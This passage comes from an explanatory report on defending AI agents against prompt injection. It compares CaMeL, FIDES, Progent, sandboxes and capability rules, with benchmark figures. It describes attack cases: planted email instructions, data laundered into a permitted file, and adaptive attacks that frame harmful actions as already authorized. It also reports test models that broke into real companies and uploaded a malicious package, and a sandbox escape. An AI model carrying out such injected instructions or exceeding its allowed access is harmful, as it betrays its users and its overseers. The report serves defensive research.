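2. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the email.
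3. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only output in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, since it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy check. If the user's policy already counts the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

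Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the budget messages. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot search the mailbox or send anything. The interpreter runs only the plan, which has no step that searches for the budget messages.

The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Willison acknowledges that his original pattern had this flaw. Separating the two models protects the choice of actions, but an attacker who controls the recipient of a planned message may not need to control anything else. CaMeL addresses this with the labels and the final check. Labels can also record who may read a document that the plan sends. If only the woman and Bob may read it, the interpreter can refuse to send it to a third person.

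Because the plan exists before any tool runs, software can also check it for problems first. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check for rules that cover a whole task. In one of its examples, a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would notice a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a simplified model of everything that could happen and searches it for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends a description to the privileged model, which can correct the plan. Because of the simplification, CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan.

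Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's main results on AgentDojo, the benchmark of tool-using tasks. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within the threat model that CaMeL's developers defined. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, so an operator would pay nearly three times as much to run the model.

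It can also be slow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that a task in which the quarantined model reviews ten emails can take more than ten seconds. According to the paper, reusing earlier plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary parsing programs cut the time and tokens by up to half in internal tests. Defenses that control an agent's actions often have high costs. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues measured up to three times the cost of an undefended agent.

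Planning first can be affordable even for agents that operate a computer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes one such design, COBRA. In a sample of tasks, its planning model used about 73,000 tokens per task and cost $0.33. A heavier form of planning used about 150,000 tokens and cost $0.59. Whether these costs are acceptable depends on the task, but few businesses would object to them when protecting a large payment.

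Writing the policies may be the harder problem. Somebody has to specify which addresses count as trusted and who may read what, and keep these rules up to date. If the policies are too strict, the system will keep asking for approval, and Willison worries that users will get tired and approve everything.

### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without seeing any of the mail, which is awkward when the right next step depends on its contents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft developed FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025), which lets the agent choose its actions one at a time and hides untrusted text from it as it works.

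Every piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if all of its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

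The agent's conversation history has labels too. When a tool returns something less trusted than the history, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the agent only the name. The agent can still pass the variable to another tool, so it can, for example, post the user's three latest emails to a colleague in Slack, a workplace chat program, without reading them.

If the agent opens a variable and reads the contents, the whole history takes on the stricter label. This is Biba's rule again. Two basic policies then determine which tool calls FIDES carries out:

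- A consequential action, such as a payment, requires that the agent chose it without untrusted text in its history. A stricter version also requires trusted values.
- An action that sends data somewhere requires that everyone who will receive the data may read it.

Some tasks need only a little information from untrusted text. Suppose the woman asks her assistant to check her latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, put the meeting in her calendar. FIDES can have a separate model without tools read the emails and answer only yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into a yes or no, so the developer can let the agent read the answer and still use the calendar. In response to a second question, the separate model extracts the date and names, which go into the calendar without passing through the agent's history.

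Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using a fixed attack and assuming the attacker knew the agent's tools. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against an agent using FIDES without its policy checks, and none with the checks on. The 21 succeeded because, without the checks, nothing stopped the agent from opening a variable and following the instructions inside.

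Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against the complete system, but the researchers reported zero after examining and reclassifying them. They did not count injections that only altered some text, or that caused an action the policy allowed, such as a Slack message that broke no confidentiality rule. The zero therefore means that no attack violated the policy, and a user might still object to some of what the policy permits. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company labeling its own data won't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

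The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking. The last column is a simple average of the four environments.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
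| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize the gain of 8 percentage points over an ordinary agent with the same checks. That is the right comparison for a company that has already decided to have the checks, but a company still deciding should look at the fall from 84 to 50 percent.

Part of this loss is intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an injection would make it do. The rest came largely from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's result on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent, so current models would probably lose less.

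FIDES also does not guarantee full noninterference. It tracks private data that the agent copies into a tool call, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent uses may still learn something about that data from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues accepted this because blocking such indirect leaks would have ruled out too many ordinary tasks.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tool calls an agent can make, without hiding anything from the agent. It is designed to fit between an existing agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and the values passed to them. For example, one rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the policy is an allowlist.

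Writing a policy for every request would be too much work for users, so a language model does it. The model writes the first version using only the user's request and the available tools, which the researchers assume an attacker can't influence. But the request may not contain enough information. If a user asks the agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in Alice's email, the first policy can allow only a search for that email. The agent then reads the list and finds that it also has to read other messages and post a summary in Slack.

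The language model can propose a new policy at this point, but it has now read text that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore compares the two policies using a solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the old policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the new policy P′ allows. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, and Progent adopts it automatically. Any other change needs approval. An injection that fools the language model can make the policy stricter, and so perhaps stop the agent from finishing its work, but it can't silently give the agent a new power.

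On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent while largely preserving the agent's performance on legitimate tasks. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In both tests, the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user.

The 1.0 percent is therefore an impressive measurement, but it isn't evidence of a bound. Automatic approval grants any harmful permission an attacker can get the language model to propose, so the low rate depends partly on how well that model resisted a fixed set of attacks. Other settings depend less on the model's resistance. Attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time when the researchers kept the first policy throughout each task, and never when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6 percent of the policy updates needed a decision,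 so this level of review may be practical, at least for important tasks.

Even a fixed policy limits only the set of possible actions. If the woman's request requires the assistant to email people whose addresses it doesn't know yet, the rules may have to allow any recipient, and an injection can use the same permission. Similarly, in most of Progent's failures on ASB, the language model allowed the attacker's tool because its name and description were so close to those of the legitimate tools.

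| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent chooses its tool calls | Writes a plan before reading any untrusted text | Chooses step by step, with untrusted text hidden | Chooses step by step and sees everything |
| What the software checks | Where each value came from and who may read it | Labels on the values and on the agent's history | The tool and its values, against a list of rules |
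| What planted text can still affect | Values that the plan uses | Values, and short answers such as yes or no | Any choice among the calls that the rules allow |
| Changes to an existing agent | Extensive | Moderate | Few |

Progent can run outside the agent and intercept its traffic, which requires no changes to the agent's code. But in this mode it can't check tools built into the agent, so an agent with such tools doesn't meet the requirement that every action go through the monitor. Protecting those tools takes a few lines of new code.

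The published results for all three systems come mostly from fixed attacks. Such attacks had also made twelve other defenses look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. Progent reduced the success rate of the benchmark's standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template and a stronger attacker would try many more approaches.

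### Sandboxes and network limits

All three systems work best when a tool has a narrow purpose, such as sending an email. A coding agent's main tool can run any command, and the earlier failures of command denylists show how hard it is to judge a command from its text. A sandbox instead limits what a command can do. The operating system might let the agent's commands change files in one project folder but block access to everything else, including stored passwords. The attacker's wording of the command doesn't matter, because the restriction applies when the command tries to open a file.

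Network limits work in a similar way. The agent's traffic can go through a program that connects only to approved sites, such as those that supply software packages. This would stop an attacker from making the email assistant open a web address that contains the budget. It wouldn't stop the assistant from emailing the budget, because the mail server has to be on the approved list, so the woman would still need a check on recipients.

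The restriction also has to apply at a level where actions can be identified reliably. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about where on the screen it may click would be useless as soon as the page changed. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages between the browser and the website. Whichever button the agent clicks, a command to delete a project has to reach the site as a recognizable request, which ceLLMate can block.

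Sandboxes are coarser than CaMeL or FIDES because they usually don't distinguish the user's wishes from an attacker's. Inside the project folder, a hijacked agent can still delete the user's work or add a hidden flaw to the code. But nobody has to label data or write a policy for each request, and the agent can work freely within the sandbox's limits. Flaws in the sandbox's enforcement can also let the agent exceed those limits.

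### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A developer can also reduce the risk by choosing which abilities to combine in one agent. In June 2025, Willison warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world, which he called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three to steal data with an injection, because the agent must be able to access the data, read the attacker's instructions, and send the data out.

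The woman's assistant has all three, and she can remove any one of them:

- Without private data, the assistant could handle a separate mailbox for public inquiries that contains nothing confidential.
- Without untrusted content, it could read only messages from her colleagues. This assumes that the mail system can verify senders and that no colleague forwards an attacker's message.
- Without outside communication, it could write drafts for her to send herself. It would also have to be unable to open web addresses or load images from them.

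The third option is probably the most practical, because it adds only one click per message and keeps nearly all of the assistant's usefulness. The click adds little protection, though, unless she reads the drafts.

The trifecta concerns data theft, but an injection can do harm without stealing anything. In the example from the UT Austin slides, a hidden instruction told an assistant to delete files. Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers this case by widening the third ability to include changing things. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't do it without supervision, such as a person's approval.

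Both rules are easy to apply because a developer can check them against a list of the agent's tools without testing any attacks, but they are crude. An agent that reads public comments and posts replies has only two of the three abilities and so satisfies the Rule of Two, but an attacker could still make it post insults or false information under the company's name. The rules also treat an assistant that can email anyone much like one that can email only three colleagues, although the second could do far less harm.

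The more detailed systems can be seen as applying the trifecta to individual pieces of data. The woman's assistant may read private data, read strangers' mail and send messages on the same day, as long as the software keeps the strangers' text from determining where the private data goes.

### Which designs have reached products

FIDES moved from research into a product in May 2026, when Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers can add it as middleware, a layer that handles the traffic between an agent and its tools. FIDES gives each piece of content an integrity label and a confidentiality label, and carries them through tool calls automatically. According to the announcement, most agents in use still relied on protective instructions to the model or on a homemade allowlist.

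FIDES is available in a toolkit, but that doesn't mean many agents use it, and developers still have to label data correctly. Narisetty and colleagues note that the released version treats unlabeled data as trusted. This default makes FIDES easier to add to an existing agent, but as with a denylist, an omission leaves the agent vulnerable.

Sandboxes have reached ordinary users more directly, for example through Cursor's default mode. Progent's developers connected it to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two widely used toolkits, but did so for their own experiments.

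Microsoft has also built prototypes for coding agents. Its *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes versions for the command-line form of GitHub Copilot and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. One scenario comes from an attack that researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier. An attacker opens an issue in a company's public software project, asking for information from one of the company's private projects to be added as a comment. A coding assistant with access to both projects may comply. Under FIDES's confidentiality policy, the private information would carry a label that limits it to the company's staff, so the software would refuse to post it in a public comment.

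## What risk remains when an agent is limited?

A bound holds whatever text the agent reads, but only if the policy forbids the harm in question, the information the policy relies on is correct, every action passes through the check, and somebody has switched the check on. Suppose the woman with the email assistant finds an allowlist of colleagues too strict because she wants the assistant to write to her dentist. She lets it send mail to any existing contact, and software outside the model checks each recipient against her address book. An injection can no longer get the budget sent to a stranger, but it can still do harm in other ways.

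### What an attacker can do with permitted mail

A hijacked assistant can do anything the check permits. It could send the budget to a supplier, or to a contact whose account the attacker has taken over. It could also write to the accounts department in the woman's name. A rough worst case, with made-up costs, might look like this:

| What the attacker achieves | Worst cost |
|---|---|
| Confidential files reach a contact whose account the attacker controls | $20,000 |
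| The company pays a false invoice | $30,000 |
| Every contact receives an abusive message or another injection | $5,000 |
| Total | $55,000 |

In the earlier example, the estimated average harm under a limit on recipients was $1,000 per successful attack, because most hijackings would probably do little harm. The worst case is $55,000. The largest part of that is the $30,000 the company will pay without a second signature, which doesn't depend on who can receive mail. A stricter payment rule would therefore reduce the worst case more than a shorter contact list would.

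A check on recipients also ignores what a message contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor the totals from some invoices and nothing else. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. Software has to track where the file's contents came from to notice the problem.

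The researchers built a monitor that does this. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, missing about one in nine. When they let it block actions, the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one agent.

### Tasks that outside text has to steer

Limiting an agent works best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. If a user asks for whatever is on a web page's to-do list, the agent's actions have to depend on that list.

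Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. Against an undefended agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a fixed attack succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the action came from the text, and 63.9 and 43.3 percent of the time in the two groups of tasks where the user had named the action. Under Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules, no group had a rate above 11 percent. For many of the tasks that left the action open, Progent's policy allowed only reading, so an injection couldn't make the agent change anything, but the agent presumably couldn't do much of what the user wanted either.

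AgentDojo hardly measures this cost, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan mid-task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes, covering shopping, software projects and everyday errands. Each task also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and, in brackets, the success rate of a fixed attack.

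| Model | No defense | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% (38%) | 7% (2%) | 0% (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% (21%) | 25% (2%) | 0% (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% (12%) | 13% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% (12%) | 3% (1%) | 0% (0%) |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it also kept the agent from doing its tasks. It writes its plan before reading any outside text, and the later steps of these tasks appear only in that text. Progent can change its policy during a task, but it had trouble choosing the right permissions among more than 30 tools. Its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it was blocking almost every useful tool.

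These figures don't predict how either system would do in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard to plan in advance. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, whereas a real owner could have approved some of the missing steps. The models were fairly old, and stronger ones might write better plans and policies. Several of the researchers had developed DRIFT, a competing defense, which completed 30 to 37 percent of the tasks with the three stronger models tested. The benchmark still shows that CaMeL's 77 percent on AgentDojo depended on having tasks it could plan from the start.

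### An independent test of Progent

In their test of Progent, published in June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Progent's developers hadn't tried, both as the agent and to write the policies. They combined the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications with all of the benchmark's attacks and ran everything three times.

| Application | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
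|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack tried to get the model to add the harmful action to the policy by presenting it as a routine step that somebody had already authorized. It succeeded slightly less often than the standard attack. The researchers suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense.

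The small model did not follow the injections in the office tasks even when undefended, so those tasks lower all three averages without showing how well Progent works. Excluding them, the averages are about 39, 6 and 4 percent. The three runs gave closely matching results, which shows that the result is reproducible. But they all used the same tasks and the same model, so they don't show whether the result would hold for other tasks.

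Under the standard attack, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2 to 27.1 percent and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The agent might have completed more tasks with a stronger policy writer.

Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle as Progent, so they had a commercial interest in a good result. But they are open about the limits and name the most important attack they didn't try, one that uses only tools the policy already permits.

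Ma and colleagues ran a second check with a stronger attacker, a language model that rewrote each injection over six rounds, knowing only whether its attempts had succeeded. In tests on agents based on GPT-4o-mini, this attacker raised the success rate against the detector PIGuard from 0 to 28.0 percent. Against Progent, which limits tool calls, it reached 7.7 percent, no real increase over the fixed attack. This supports the view that a limit on tool calls is harder to get around than a detector.

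Estimates of how much Progent reduces task completion vary much more than estimates of its security. Ma and colleagues measured a drop of at most 7 percentage points, Narisetty and colleagues 18 points, and Li and colleagues 47 points with GPT-4o. A buyer would have to measure the drop on its own tasks.

### Approval requests that people wave through

Many systems handle the difficult cases by asking the user. This makes the user a guard, and people miss a lot of attacks.

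According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

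The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most requests with a classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The classifier did far better than the testers, but it can also be wrong, so it doesn't put a bound on the remaining risk.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, a 2026 study of permission requests, only 3 of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Even a careful reader may not be able to tell what a request would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but would let any code in the script run.

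Better approval requests help somewhat. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge an agent's proposed actions. The volunteers approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe actions with an ordinary request and 24.2 percent with the best design, which quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. They also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate actions with that design, 85.8 percent instead of 91.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, since a plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 percent. The study was too small to establish that the new layout was better than the log.

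Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily stop an agent from going beyond its task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes did so, for example by reading bank transactions. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

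### Wrong labels and policies

The check on the woman's mail depends on her address book containing only people she trusts. Some mail programs save an address automatically when their user replies to it. An attacker could send her a harmless question, wait for an answer, and then send the injection as an existing contact. The software would enforce the rule correctly, even though she has no reason to trust the sender.

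Systems that label data have the same weakness where the labels originate. Most of them trust whatever the user types. Narisetty and colleagues note that if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text, every later label based on that text will be wrong.

Policies can also be too broad. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had written rules that allow any command starting with `python`. A Python program can do almost anything, so such a rule barely limits the agent.

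Having a model write or apply the policy saves work but adds another source of error. Yan tested a model that classified tools by their descriptions, such as those that spend money or delete things. Software could then use these labels to apply the user's rules. When a user forbade one kind of action, 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have blocked got through. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11 percent. The test used ordinary descriptions, but a malicious developer could write a misleading one.

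Such errors are hard to avoid because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, requests often leave out much of the information the agent needs. The agent may have to get the rest from text an attacker could have written.

### Side channels

A side channel lets information get out, or lets an attacker influence an action, in a way that the labels don't track. Suppose a plan sets "send reply" to yes, then changes it to no if a stranger's message contains the word "stop". If the word is missing, the second step never runs, so the value stays at yes. The software may still label that value as trusted because the plan wrote it, even though the stranger determined it by leaving out the word. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this gap in CaMeL's interpreter.

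Blocking an action can also leak information. If the software blocks a message only when a secret has a certain value, anyone who can tell whether it was blocked learns one yes-or-no fact about the secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that one such fact per run would usually be tolerable. But CaMeL tries again after a failure, so the facts can add up. Ten of them can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify somebody's salary to the nearest thousand dollars.

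CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels and said the system is vulnerable to them. Most attackers would probably find these less attractive than sending the accounts department a fraudulent request. The side channels matter more when the secret is short, such as a password-reset code, and the attacker can try many times.

### Misleading text and jailbreaks

An attacker may be able to cause harm through the assistant's summary alone. The summary could give the wrong time for a meeting or the wrong bank account for a supplier, and the user would then cause the harm by acting on it. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from the defense's aims.

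These attacks may also be easier to carry out than ones that abandon the user's task. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with injections designed to keep most of a correct answer but introduce an error or something harmful, allowing three attempts per task. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, ordinary injections succeeded on 3.2 percent of language tasks, while injections designed to produce a plausible wrong answer succeeded on 36.7 percent. All seven models were more vulnerable to the plausible errors. The program that wrote these attacks had access to a correct answer for each task, which a real attacker might not have.

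A company can protect some facts by not relying on the model to supply them. For example, its payment software could take a supplier's bank details from the company's own records and ignore any given in the email or summary. This works for a few important values but not for a whole summary.

Limiting an agent does almost nothing to stop a jailbreak, because the harm is in the answer itself. Under the formal guarantee from the previous section, untrusted text can't affect protected actions. In a jailbreak, the untrusted text is the user's request and the protected action is the answer, so a model that met the guarantee would have to give every user the same answer, whatever they asked.

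Limits still help when a user persuades an agent to take a harmful action, such as attacking another company's computers. A sandbox without network access would stop that attack however the user phrased the request, but it wouldn't stop the agent from explaining how to carry it out.

### The 2026 misconfiguration incidents

A sandbox helps only if it is closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes several that weren't. Anthropic was testing how well its models could break into computers, using fictional companies on networks that were supposed to be isolated. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions stated that they had no access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which ran the test environments, knew about the connection.

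Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get further into a security company's infrastructure. A research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

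Anthropic found these incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI's models got out of a closed sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models didn't have to break out of anything.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic had first said that the models believed the targets were simulated, but it now concluded that they had been reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

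These incidents show how easily people can assume that a limit is in force, though they aren't examples of prompt injection, since nobody had planted instructions for the models. The test's designers had a policy of no internet access and stated it in the model's instructions, but nothing enforced it. The connection stayed open for months without causing any obvious problem, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed the attacks.

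The number of incidents is a poor estimate of how often enforcement fails. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But an open connection does no visible harm until a model uses it, so many more runs may have had one. The failures also weren't independent, because the same partner had built all the affected environments, and one mistake in a shared setup can disable the limit in every run that uses it.

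Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on environment configuration as its only layer of defense. The company now asks testing partners to verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Its review of internal tests also found other misconfigured sandboxes, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

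### Estimating the worst permitted harm

For a detector, the basic measurement is the share of attacks it catches. The owner of a bounded agent can instead assume that the attacker has already hijacked the model, and estimate two other things. One is the worst harm the bound permits, W. The other is the probability q that enforcement fails, in which case the harm could be as high as H. The expected loss from one hijacking is then at most:

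(1 − q) × W + q × H

Suppose an agent with no limits would let an attacker copy the woman's whole mailbox and get a false invoice paid, for a total loss of $200,000. If the check on recipients has a 5 percent chance of failing, the owner can compare two improvements.

| Protection | q | W | H | Upper limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing contacts only | 5% | $55,000 | $200,000 | $62,250 |
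| Same rule, more reliable enforcement | 1% | $55,000 | $200,000 | $56,450 |
| Same rule, plus a $5,000 limit on payments | 5% | $30,000 | $175,000 | $37,250 |

The payment limit helps more in this case. It lowers both W and H because the payment software enforces it separately, so it still works if the check on recipients fails. The table assumes that the limit itself never fails. With a much larger H, such as the loss of a company's entire customer database, making enforcement more reliable could easily help more.

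To estimate W, a tester can take the model's place and make any tool calls that the software permits, looking for the most damaging combination. The tester doesn't have to find an injection that works, so the estimate remains valid when somebody invents a better one. The tester does have to repeat the test when the agent gets a new tool or the address book changes.

Estimating q requires attempts at forbidden actions. A script could try every hour to send a message from the assistant's account to a test address outside the contact list, and suspend the assistant if the message arrives. This would quickly show if somebody had switched the check off. It wouldn't reveal an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's models exploited, or an open route that the script doesn't try, such as opening a web address. To find those, the owner needs people to read the code and outside testers to attack it, and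 the estimate of q will still be partly a judgment.

Attack success rates are still useful for harms that the bound permits. W measures how much a false invoice could cost, but not how often an injection would get one into the woman's summary. If the company can't afford to lose $30,000, it has to measure that rate or tighten the bound.
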